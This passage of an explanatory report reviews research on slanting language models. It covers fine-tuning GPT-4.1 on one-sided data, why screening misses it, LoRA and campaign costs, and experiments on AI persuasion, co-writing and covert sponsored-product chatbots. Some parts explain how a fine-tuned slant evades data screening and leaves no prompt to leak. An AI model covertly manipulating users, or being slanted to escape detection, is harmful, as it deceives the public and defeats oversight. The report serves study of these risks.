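| Business and finance, right-leaning | 62 | −0.13 |
| Business and finance, left-leaning | 62 | +0.15 |
| Musical taste, country | 100 | −0.22 |
| Musical taste, hip-hop, indie and pop | 100 | +0.15 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.15 |
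| Explainers from right-leaning think tanks | 147 | −0.07 |
| Explainers from left-leaning think tanks | 92 | +0.11 |

The original GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.58, slightly left of centre, so the right-leaning economics model ended up slightly right of centre, and it moved on all ten subjects. Training on answers that expressed a liking for country music moved the model about as far as training on 200 economics answers, though the country music answers never mentioned policy. The think-tank explainers also had an effect, and people wrote them, so the effect doesn't depend on machine-written training text. However, the explainers were openly political and covered some of the test subjects.

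The supplement-marketing set, 50 pieces of sales advice, comes closest to the Millbrook reports because it is slanted but true. Every claim has some research behind it and every dose is within the range that studies have tested, but the answers stress whatever favours the product and end by inviting the customer to buy. The researchers tested the model fine-tuned on this set with 40 prompts in which users describe dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how firmly the model pushed back, the original scored 0.74 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.59.

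A food safety set gave a similar result. Its answers were meant to keep the facts of a scientific version and change only the tone, to sound like a wellness magazine, and the score fell to 0.58. The deliberately false set lowered it to 0.10. The model trained on the supplement set may have picked up a salesperson's habits more than an ideology. When a user suggested that the world would be better off without landlords, it largely agreed and ended with "Want to join the housing reading group?"

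### Five examples in the prompt

The comparison with few-shot prompting came out differently for the two sides:

| Economics set | Economics, prompted | Economics, fine-tuned | Other subjects, prompted | Other subjects, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Left-leaning | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.15 | +0.19 |

Five examples in the prompt produced most of the shift in both directions on economics. On other subjects, they produced most of the leftward shift but almost none of the rightward one, with amplification of about −0.19 for the right-leaning set and +0.04 for the left-leaning one. Graham and colleagues conclude that a few-shot prompt shows which direction fine-tuning will push a model. That holds for the left-leaning set, but with the right-leaning one the prompted model moved slightly left on criminal justice, where the fine-tuned model moved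 furthest right. GPT-4.1 leans left to begin with, so a few examples may be enough to move it further left, while moving it right on unrelated subjects takes training.

### Extreme answers

The researchers also wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views, such as race science, and 85 for extreme left-wing ones, such as support for revolutionary violence. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1:

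| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Musical taste, country | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Workplace advice | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Supplement marketing | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Food safety, pseudoscience | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Slant can't explain all of the rise in extreme answers. The balanced economics model scored as high on the right-wing prompts as the right-leaning one, and the right-leaning model also became more extreme on the left-wing prompts. In a later run of the right-wing prompts, the original model scored 0.14, the balanced model 0.29 and the right-leaning model 0.40, so training on balanced data produced more than half of the rise seen with right-leaning data. Earlier work that Graham and colleagues cite found that almost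 any fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, which probably accounts for some of the extreme answers. The country-music model's result is harder to explain this way, because it scored more than twice as high on right-wing prompts as its left-coded counterpart, which scored 0.28.

### How well the result holds up

The balanced set is the most useful control because it has the same questions and academic style without the intended slant. It moved the average by only −0.05. The researchers also asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, where a political shift would make little sense. On these, the right-leaning economics model moved by 0.02 and the left-leaning one by 0.05.

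A model's rating of another model's politics could be wrong, so the researchers also ran a test that needs no judge. The models chose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer to 159 questions. The original chose the left-coded answer 70 percent of the time, the right-leaning economics model 42 percent, the balanced one 59 percent and the left-leaning one 86 percent. In the first version of the test, the right-coded answer always came first. The right-leaning model had become strongly biased toward the first answer, which inflated its shift from 27 points to 38. The researchers caught the problem by running the questions in both orders.

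Three judge models from other families agreed with GPT-4.1 on the direction of nearly all the significant shifts, but less on their size. The models also moved as expected on human-written questionnaires. On a German voting-advice tool, the original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens, while the country-music model agreed most with the AfD, the rightmost party in parliament. The right-leaning economics model still agreed most with the Greens, but at 75 percent, compared with the original's 86 percent. No model except the pseudoscience one lost more than a percentage point on a school mathematics test, so a routine check of ability would not reveal the slant.

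Mixing in an equal number of ordinary questions and answers reduced the slant unevenly. The left-leaning economics model kept about half its shift and still showed a significant change on all ten subjects, while the right-leaning model still showed one on two.

The researchers repeated the work on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and the results were weaker. The left-leaning economics set moved it by +0.09 and the right-leaning set by −0.04, but the balanced set moved it by −0.06, so on that measure the rightward shift can't be attributed to right-leaning content. The forced-choice test separated the sets better. Gemma chose the left-coded answer 39 percent of the time before training, 21 percent after the right-leaning set, 32 percent after the balanced one and 46 percent after the left-leaning one.

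The study's error ranges mostly reflect variation between test questions. They don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training, which matters when a training set has only 50 examples. The general finding that a narrow slant can spread rests on many datasets and two models, but the size of any one shift is much less certain.

### Screening the training data

All the GPT-4.1 datasets passed OpenAI's screening, so checking each example for harmful content can't be relied on to stop a slant that lies in what the examples have in common. Reading a sample by hand may also miss the slant. If 2 percent of a training set is slanted, as in the mix Chen and colleagues tested, a reviewer who reads 20 random examples has a 67 percent chance ($0.98^{20}$) of seeing no slanted ones.

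Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* that standard safety filters, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective, detect toxic or explicit text but not political slant. They fine-tuned liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model to calibrate a better test for slant.

A provider would do better to compare the trained model's answers with the original's on subjects that the training data never mentioned. This takes far more computing than the training. Graham and colleagues used 199 million tokens in their main round of tests, 63 times as many as they used to train all 22 versions of GPT-4.1. They suggest few-shot prompting as a cheap preview, but for the right-leaning economics set it would have shown almost no shift outside economics.

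Providers can also stop offering fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it had closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. These restrictions don't affect open-weight models, which people can train on their own machines without any screening.

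### Training a small part of the model

In a common setup, training all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store its value, its gradient and the optimizer's records. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, while the Nvidia A40 card that Agiza and colleagues used has 48.

They got around this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

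$$W' = W + BA$$

(In practice the program also multiplies $BA$ by a constant.) If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the developer chooses. LoRA trains $r(d + k)$ numbers, while full fine-tuning would train $dk$. Because $r$ is small, $BA$ can represent only a limited set of changes to $W$, but those seem to be enough to change a model's tone or slant.

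Agiza and colleagues used a rank of 16. In Llama3-8B, one layer contains seven large matrices. If a developer adds a pair to each of them, the count is:

| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Original weights | LoRA weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for attention | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 | 262,144 |
| 2 more for attention | 4,096 × 1,024 | 8,388,608 | 163,840 |
| 3 for the rest of the layer | 4,096 × 14,336 | 176,160,768 | 884,736 |
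| Total | | 218,103,808 | 1,310,720 |

LoRA therefore trains 0.6 percent as many numbers. Across all 32 layers, that is about 42 million numbers, which fit in a file of about 84 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the full model. Someone who wants a dozen partisan voices can store one copy of the model and swap between a dozen small files, instead of storing a dozen full models.

LoRA saves less computing time than memory, because every training text still has to pass through the whole model. But training on so few examples is quick anyway. Graham and colleagues trained 16 sets of LoRA weights for Gemma-3 in about 1.3 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, or about five minutes each.

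### What it costs

As a rule of thumb, full training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two of them go into the prediction, and four into working out how to change the weights. Putting a billion tokens through the smallest GPT-2 therefore takes

$$6 \times (1.24 \times 10^8) \times 10^9 \approx 7.4 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. That is roughly what Jiang and colleagues needed for one party, since their model went through 100 million words ten times. Their graphics card, which went on sale in 2016, might sustain 3 trillion operations a second, about a third of its maximum, and would finish in 2.9 days. At 300 trillion a second, a reasonable rate for an H100, the same job takes 41 minutes.

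If the older computer draws 300 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the job uses about $4 of electricity. On an H100 rented at $3 an hour, the same job costs about $2, and even at $10 an hour it would cost only $7.

For GPT-4.1, *2025/2026 Complete OpenAI Model Cost Calculator* gives a price of $25 per million training tokens. Costbench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing* has the same figure as the top of OpenAI's range, and lists $0.48 to $8 for Together AI, a competing service. These are the costs at $25 per million tokens and $3 an hour:

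| Training job | Tokens, counting repeats | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 2016 graphics card | 1 billion | $4 |
| GPT-2 small, rented H100 | 1 billion | $2 |
| GPT-4.1, one economics set | about 183,000 | $4.58 |
| GPT-4.1, supplement marketing | 39,560 | $0.99 |
| GPT-4.1, one musical taste set | about 19,400 | $0.49 |
| Gemma-3 12B with LoRA, average set | | $0.24 |

The price of a training run has hardly changed since GPT-2, because a much larger model now processes far less text. The amount of slanted writing needed has fallen a great deal. The musical taste questions and answers total about 4,900 tokens, not counting repeats, or fewer than 4,000 words. One person could write that in a few days, and another language model could do it in minutes.

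These figures leave out failed attempts, which in the project by Graham and colleagues used more tokens than the final experiments. They also leave out the work of choosing and checking examples. Costbench lists $2,000 for data preparation among the hidden costs of OpenAI's service, which is several hundred times the price of any run in the table.

A model saves the most money on writing the articles. Suppose a campaign wants 1,000 articles of 800 words each. A freelancer who charges 10 cents a word would cost $80,000. A model would produce roughly 1.1 million tokens, which would cost about $30 at the $28 per million that OpenAI has charged for output from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. A small open-weight model would cost less. If an editor paid $30 an hour then spends five minutes on each article, the total rises to about $2,530. Nearly all of that is the editor's pay, so the quality of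 the writing now affects the budget more than the price of training does. A GPT-2 that produced unusable text half the time would save much less, however cheap it was to train.

### Is fine-tuning still needed?

A modern model can write a slanted article without fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 wrote one-sided versions of news stories when Khatiwada and colleagues asked for them, and GLM-5.2 slanted 60 articles as Liu instructed. A prompt costs nothing to prepare, and its author can change it in a minute. Prompting can also have a stronger effect than fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues report a comparison involving a version of GPT-4.1 that another team had fine-tuned to say it was conscious. On 20 related attitudes, such as wanting more autonomy, that model gave the expected answer 31.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent for GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning when it was told to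 pretend it was conscious.

Nobody has run exactly that comparison for political slant. The few-shot prompts in the economics experiment contained examples of one-sided economics, whereas a propagandist would more likely ask outright for a conservative or progressive article. The researchers also tried a prompt describing a market-minded economist, though that isn't the same as asking for partisan writing. It changed the model's tone a good deal and its politics less consistently.

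Fine-tuning has advantages over prompting for someone who runs a chatbot or many accounts. The slant persists in every conversation, even on subjects the operator never thought to mention in a prompt. Training can also overcome a model's default behavior. Wachter and colleagues found that untuned models often avoid ideological questions, and the economics experiment suggests that a few examples in a prompt may not move a model far against its original lean.

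A fine-tuned model also has no written instruction that could leak and reveal what the operator wanted, as a prompt can. An outsider would therefore have to ask the model many questions to detect a slant, and preferably compare its answers with the original model's.

The last advantage is independence from a provider. A company that hosts a model can read the prompts, close the account or retire the model. OpenAI, for example, will eventually retire the models underneath its customers' fine-tuned versions. An operator who downloads an open-weight model avoids these risks even without fine-tuning it, but LoRA also makes it cheap to give the model a lasting slant.

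Slant that spreads to other subjects can also harm the operator. Someone who fine-tunes a chatbot to favour low taxes may find it giving pseudoscientific answers about race, which would embarrass most campaigns and draw attention to the bot. Prompting a model for a single article is less risky, since a person can read the result before publishing it. A chatbot answers the public directly, so its operator would have to test it on far more subjects than the fine-tuning covered.

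## Does slanted machine-written text change what people believe or buy?

Slanted text from a language model can change what people say they believe, and a slanted shopping assistant can change what they choose. Articles by GPT-3 persuaded American readers nearly as well as real foreign propaganda, and conversations with newer models moved political opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale. But most of these results come from paid participants who answered questions right after a single session. Researchers have much less evidence about people who come across such text while browsing.

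### How strong framing effects are

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing. On average, framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in more realistic experiments, where participants saw competing frames.

To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers usually divide the difference between two groups' average answers, $M_1$ and $M_2$, by the standard deviation $s$, which measures how widely individual answers spread:

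$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

By a common convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. If text framed against speed cameras had a medium effect in Millbrook, a typical person who read it would end up more hostile to the cameras than 69 percent of the people who hadn't. With a small effect the figure would be 58 percent, and with no effect 50 percent.

A simple model explains why competition weakens framing. Suppose that a person's opinion is a weighted average of how they rate each aspect of an issue:

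$$O = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the rating of aspect $i$, and $w_i$ is how much that aspect counts at the moment. A frame mostly changes the weights. Take a Millbrook resident who rates the cameras at −2 for their cost and +3 for safety:

| What the resident has read | Weight on cost | Weight on safety | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Economic report | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
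| Crime report | 0.2 | 0.8 | +2.0 |
| Both reports | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

Either report alone shifts the resident's opinion by 1.5 points, and the two together cancel out. Prior views also weaken the effect of framing. Someone who has argued about the cameras for years has settled weights, so the economic report might raise the weight on cost only to 0.55, which lowers the opinion to +0.25. A resident who rates the cameras at −2 on both counts will stay at −2 whatever the weights are.

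In practice, opposing frames rarely cancel out completely. In experiments on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally, competition between frames changed their effects but didn't eliminate them. A frame's quality also mattered more than how often people saw it. This is a problem for anyone hoping to persuade people with bulk text, because a language model can repeat a frame at almost no cost but doesn't necessarily make it better.

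### GPT-3 against real propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared machine-written articles with ones that propagandists had used. They chose six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert, probably state-aligned campaigns from Iran or Russia. They had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic, using few-shot prompting without fine-tuning. The prompt contained a sentence or two with the original's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other topics as examples of style and length.

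In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and said how much they agreed with the main claim of each. As a control, they also rated the claims for the other four topics without reading about them. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, and another was that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.

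| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt and best article on each topic | 52.7% |

The researchers edited the prompt by replacing the original propaganda's sentences with a plain statement of the claim and correcting the English in the examples. Either editing the prompt this way or removing two bad articles out of 18 was enough that the gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. A fluent English speaker can do either very quickly.

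The last row makes GPT-3 look more persuasive than it would be in practice. The "best" article on each topic is the one that scored highest with these respondents, so a propagandist would need to run their own survey to find it. Some of these articles will also have scored highest partly by luck and would do less well with new readers.

The 19-point rise isn't a framing effect in the narrow sense either, because the articles made factual claims, some of them false, on subjects that many respondents had probably never thought about. Someone who has just read that Saudi Arabia will help pay for the wall, and nothing to the contrary, has little reason to disagree. People seem to have accepted the claims without much trust in the source. Only 38.7 percent called the original propaganda trustworthy, fewer than agreed with it, and GPT-3's articles were rated at least as trustworthy. The effect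 was fairly consistent across parties, demographic groups and levels of news consumption.

Goldstein and colleagues think their estimate may be a lower bound on how persuasive language models can be, because later models write better and a campaign could publish many articles that make the same claim in different words. The first reason is sound, but the second assumes that repetition adds a good deal of persuasion, and the most direct test of this assumption gives it little support.

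### The same claim in many wordings

Influence campaigns often post one message word for word from many accounts. People tend to judge a claim as truer when they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. But identical posts look coordinated, and readers who notice may resist them. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could avoid this problem by rewording the message each time.

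The researchers took repeated posts from two real campaigns: #StopTheSteal, which spread false claims about the 2020 US election, and #Plandemic, which claimed that an elite was using covid-19 to gain money and power. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the posts. The new versions had a 44 percent more varied vocabulary, and a program measured their similarity in meaning as about 7 percent lower. The researchers then showed 1,200 people either the paraphrased posts, the verbatim ones or unrelated control posts.

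| Outcome | Paraphrased, compared with control | Verbatim, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim (six-point scale) | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| Perceived consensus on the broad narrative | +1.73 (significant) | +1.20 |
| Intention to share a post | −0.06 | −0.19 (significant) |

Neither copying nor paraphrasing significantly raised belief in the exact claim, a related claim or the campaign's broad narrative. Paraphrasing did make people think that more of the public accepted the narrative. The experiment doesn't establish whether paraphrasing had a larger effect than copying on this outcome, because the two groups differed by only 0.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.96 to 2.02. Dash and colleagues also found little evidence of a difference between the two on most other outcomes.

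Paraphrasing may have a smaller advantage over verbatim repetition in getting posts shared. Verbatim repetition made people less willing to share a post, perhaps because it looked like spam, while paraphrasing had no significant effect. The direct comparison between the two again fell just short of significance.

The choice of claims may explain why belief hardly changed. They were notorious, and participants rated them between 2.5 and 2.9 out of 6 on average, so most had probably made up their minds already. In an unplanned analysis, perceived consensus rose more among people who knew less about the topic. Republicans, who were more likely to believe the claims at the start, also shifted more than Democrats. Together with the GPT-3 experiment, these results suggest that machine-written propaganda works best on subjects where readers have no settled view, though the two studies differ too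 much to compare directly.

### Persuasion by conversation

A chatbot can answer a reader's objections, which an article can't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversation adds to persuasion and what makes a model more persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated some statements on an issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model told to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns.

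In the average condition, opinions moved 9.4 points further toward the model's position than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Conversations moved opinions more than these messages did, by 2.9 points (41 percent) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52 percent) with GPT-4.5, so the messages alone must have moved opinions by about 7 points. That is a large effect for one short text, and it is a better guide to what a slanted article might do than the chatbot results are.

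The researchers then compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open-weight models | +2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Asking the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | +1.59 |
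| Personalisation | +0.43 |

A reward model scores another model's output. The researchers made theirs by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on some laptops, from about 6 points to about 9. It was then about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Across all the models, the biggest gain from training for persuasion was 51 percent.

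The researchers fine-tuned open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The models' claims became 4.9 percentage points more accurate, but any gain in persuasiveness was small and not significant. Evidently, a model that imitates successful conversations learns how they sound but not which reply will persuade the person it is talking to. The reward model was trained on data about how people's opinions changed, which took tens of thousands of paid conversations to collect. A small group can therefore fine-tune a model to have a slant for a few dollars, but would need to spend a good deal more to make it unusually persuasive, unless somebody shares a reward model.

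Many commentators have worried about personalisation, because a machine could write a different argument for every voter. The researchers tried three versions, and none increased persuasion by more than one point. The most elaborate version used participants' age, gender, ideology and party, as well as their reasons for their initial view.

The commercial models improved less with the reward model, possibly because their replies vary less, which gives it less to choose from. But their developers can change them a great deal. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues predict from their results on model size that training a model with 100 times the computation would add only 3.2 points.

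### More claims, less accuracy

The researchers also gave the models eight instructions on how to persuade. The instruction to use facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument to fit the listener's values, did worse than the simple instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw people out about their own experiences. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

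This reduces accuracy. A model with web search rated 81 percent of all the claims as accurate, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. Using the reward model on the open-weight models lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one.

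But the false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, more false claims didn't go with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that produces 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of true ones that help its case.

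If that is right, a propagandist can use only true but one-sided facts, like those in the Millbrook reports, and be almost as persuasive. The experiments didn't test this directly, because none compared a strictly accurate one-sided model with the others.

The researchers also estimated that a model using the best combination of everything they had tried would have an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially opposed its position. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

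### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant that suggests how to finish a sentence can have a slant. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with a language-model assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts.

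In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) reports that participants with a slanted assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to produce a paragraph supporting the view it was slanted toward. In a survey afterwards, they were also significantly more likely to hold that view themselves. The survey matters because participants might have agreed in writing only because accepting a suggestion is easier than typing.

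Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, ran two more experiments for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. GPT-3.5 offered some of them phrases of about 24 words that favoured the tests, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. On a scale from 1 to 5, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's than those of people who wrote alone, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

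Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without help. Their opinions moved less, so learning new arguments doesn't fully explain the shift. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted no suggestions. That result is less secure than the others because users chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may already have differed from the rest.

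The second experiment dealt with that problem by measuring opinions weeks beforehand. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned left or right depending on the topic. The opinions of writers with the assistant shifted in the direction of its suggestions, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

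According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most rejected the idea that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right after, but neither step reduced the shift in their views. Williams-Ceci had expected warnings to help, since similar ones have worked against misinformation, and wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each biased suggestion.

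It isn't clear why writing has this effect. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The suggestions may also bring one side's arguments to mind, much as a frame gives more weight to one aspect of an issue. This last explanation would fit the people whose opinions shifted even though they accepted none of the suggestions, but the experiments can't distinguish between the three explanations.

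### Steering shoppers

Political attitudes are hard to measure, and a half-point shift on a scale might not lead anyone to act. Shopping experiments can record a choice instead. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

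Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books up the results. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One of the chatbot's four versions put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and the other three were instructed to persuade. One of the persuasive versions also showed a warning and labeled each promoted book "Sponsored", and another was instructed to hide what it was doing.

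| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot tried to persuade, the share of people who picked a sponsored book was nearly triple that with the search page, as we would expect if the chatbot had won over half of those who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored one. Switching from search to chat made little difference by itself, so the effect came from what the model wrote about the books. An instruction in the prompt was enough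 to produce it without any fine-tuning, and the five models didn't differ significantly.

Only 22 percent of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. When the chatbot hid its persuasion, fewer people noticed and fewer chose a sponsored book. An advertiser who wants secrecy therefore gives up some sales, but the covert chatbot still sold nearly twice as many sponsored books as the search page.

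The warning and label lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Disclosure may still help, since the study's standard errors suggest the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. Even a fall of 12.5 points would leave the chatbot's sponsored share far above the search page's. Participants in this group also scored only 35 percent on detection, although they were shown the label. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people didn't connect a "Sponsored" label with bias in the chatbot's advice.

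### How much did the shoppers care?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences among the five groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest, because people who had only gone along with it would have been more likely to take the dollar.

The same figures also suggest that most participants cared little which book they picked, since around two-thirds preferred a dollar to it. People are easy to steer between options that matter little to them. The experiment is good evidence about cheap, similar products, which make up a lot of online shopping, but it can't show that a chatbot would persuade someone to take the wrong mortgage. The version of GPT-4.1 that Graham and colleagues fine-tuned on supplement marketing would be more worrying as a sales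 tool, but they examined only its answers, not what customers did.

When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again, about 5 percent of participants in each persuasion group, on net, gave up a book they had first kept, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept theirs. The drop was the same in the group that had seen labels all along, which again suggests that participants had not taken in the labels. Almost nobody in the search group changed their mind.

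A shopping assistant can also slant text without being told to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four older or smaller models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two ratings differed in about 22 percent of cases. For the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

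Some of those changes are debatable. One reviewer liked a tablet's apps and speed but was returning it because it had too little storage. GPT-4o-mini classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but a negative summary seems fair for a product the reviewer is returning. Alessa and colleagues did not test the summaries on shoppers; they assume, based on earlier psychology research, that a change of tone will affect decisions. The direction of the change probably matters too, since consumer research cited in *First Impressions* (2026) found that negative reviews can influence purchases more than positive ones. A summary that omits a complaint could therefore mislead a buyer more than one that tones down praise.

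### From one session to daily life

People fear that many exposures to cheap slanted text over months will have lasting effects on how readers who are barely paying attention vote or spend. These experiments instead mostly measured immediate effects on people who were paid to read or write with some care for a few minutes.

The best evidence on lasting change comes from the British conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first experiment again a month later and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a single conversation with GPT-4o remained. This result may not apply to articles, since people may remember a conversation better than an article they skimmed. Neither the GPT-3 propaganda experiment nor the work on writing assistants included a follow-up.

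The paraphrasing experiment comes closest to testing repeated exposure, though its participants saw all the posts in one sitting. The posts changed what participants thought others believed but did not clearly change what they believed themselves. Several months of such posts might have a larger effect, or readers might grow tired of them. Real audiences also see opposing posts, which the framing experiments suggest would remove much of the effect.

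Attention may be the larger obstacle. Most participants in the British study stayed longer than the two turns required to collect their fee, so people don't necessarily find political chats with a machine tedious, but these participants had signed up for a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues describe attention as a critical bottleneck, and cite early work suggesting that it is hardest to get people to have the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best.

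As a rough calculation, suppose 100,000 people see a link to a slanted article and 2 percent of them read it. If the article raises agreement with its claim by 19 points, as GPT-3's propaganda did, about 380 of the 2,000 readers will come to agree. If 40 percent of that effect lasts a month, about 150 will still agree. Both the 19-point and 40 percent figures are generous, because the first comes from paid readers who saw no opposing article and the second comes from conversations.

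Mor Naaman, who co-wrote the writing-assistant studies, told Science News that swinging an election could take only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". At the rate in the example, a campaign would have to show its link to about 13 million people, roughly the state's population, to persuade that many. It would have changed 20,000 minds about one claim rather than 20,000 votes, and framing had negligible effects on behaviour in the experiments that Amsalem and Zoizner pooled.

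Naaman was talking about assistants, though, and they reach people differently. A writing assistant doesn't have to win each person's attention as an article does, because its suggestions appear wherever the person is typing. A shopping chatbot also has people's attention already, because they have asked it for advice. A slant in a widely used assistant could reach millions of people every day without anyone having to spread it. The half-point shift was measured right after one short essay, and Dolan notes that nobody yet knows whether it would fade over the following weeks or build up with repeated use.

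## Who has used language models to slant news, and what did they gain?

The best-documented users are influence operations linked to Russia, which have used language models to rewrite articles from real outlets and fill hundreds of fake news sites. This let them publish far more, but few people read the rewritten articles. The stories that spread were mostly ones that people had made up with a particular target in mind.

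### DC Weekly

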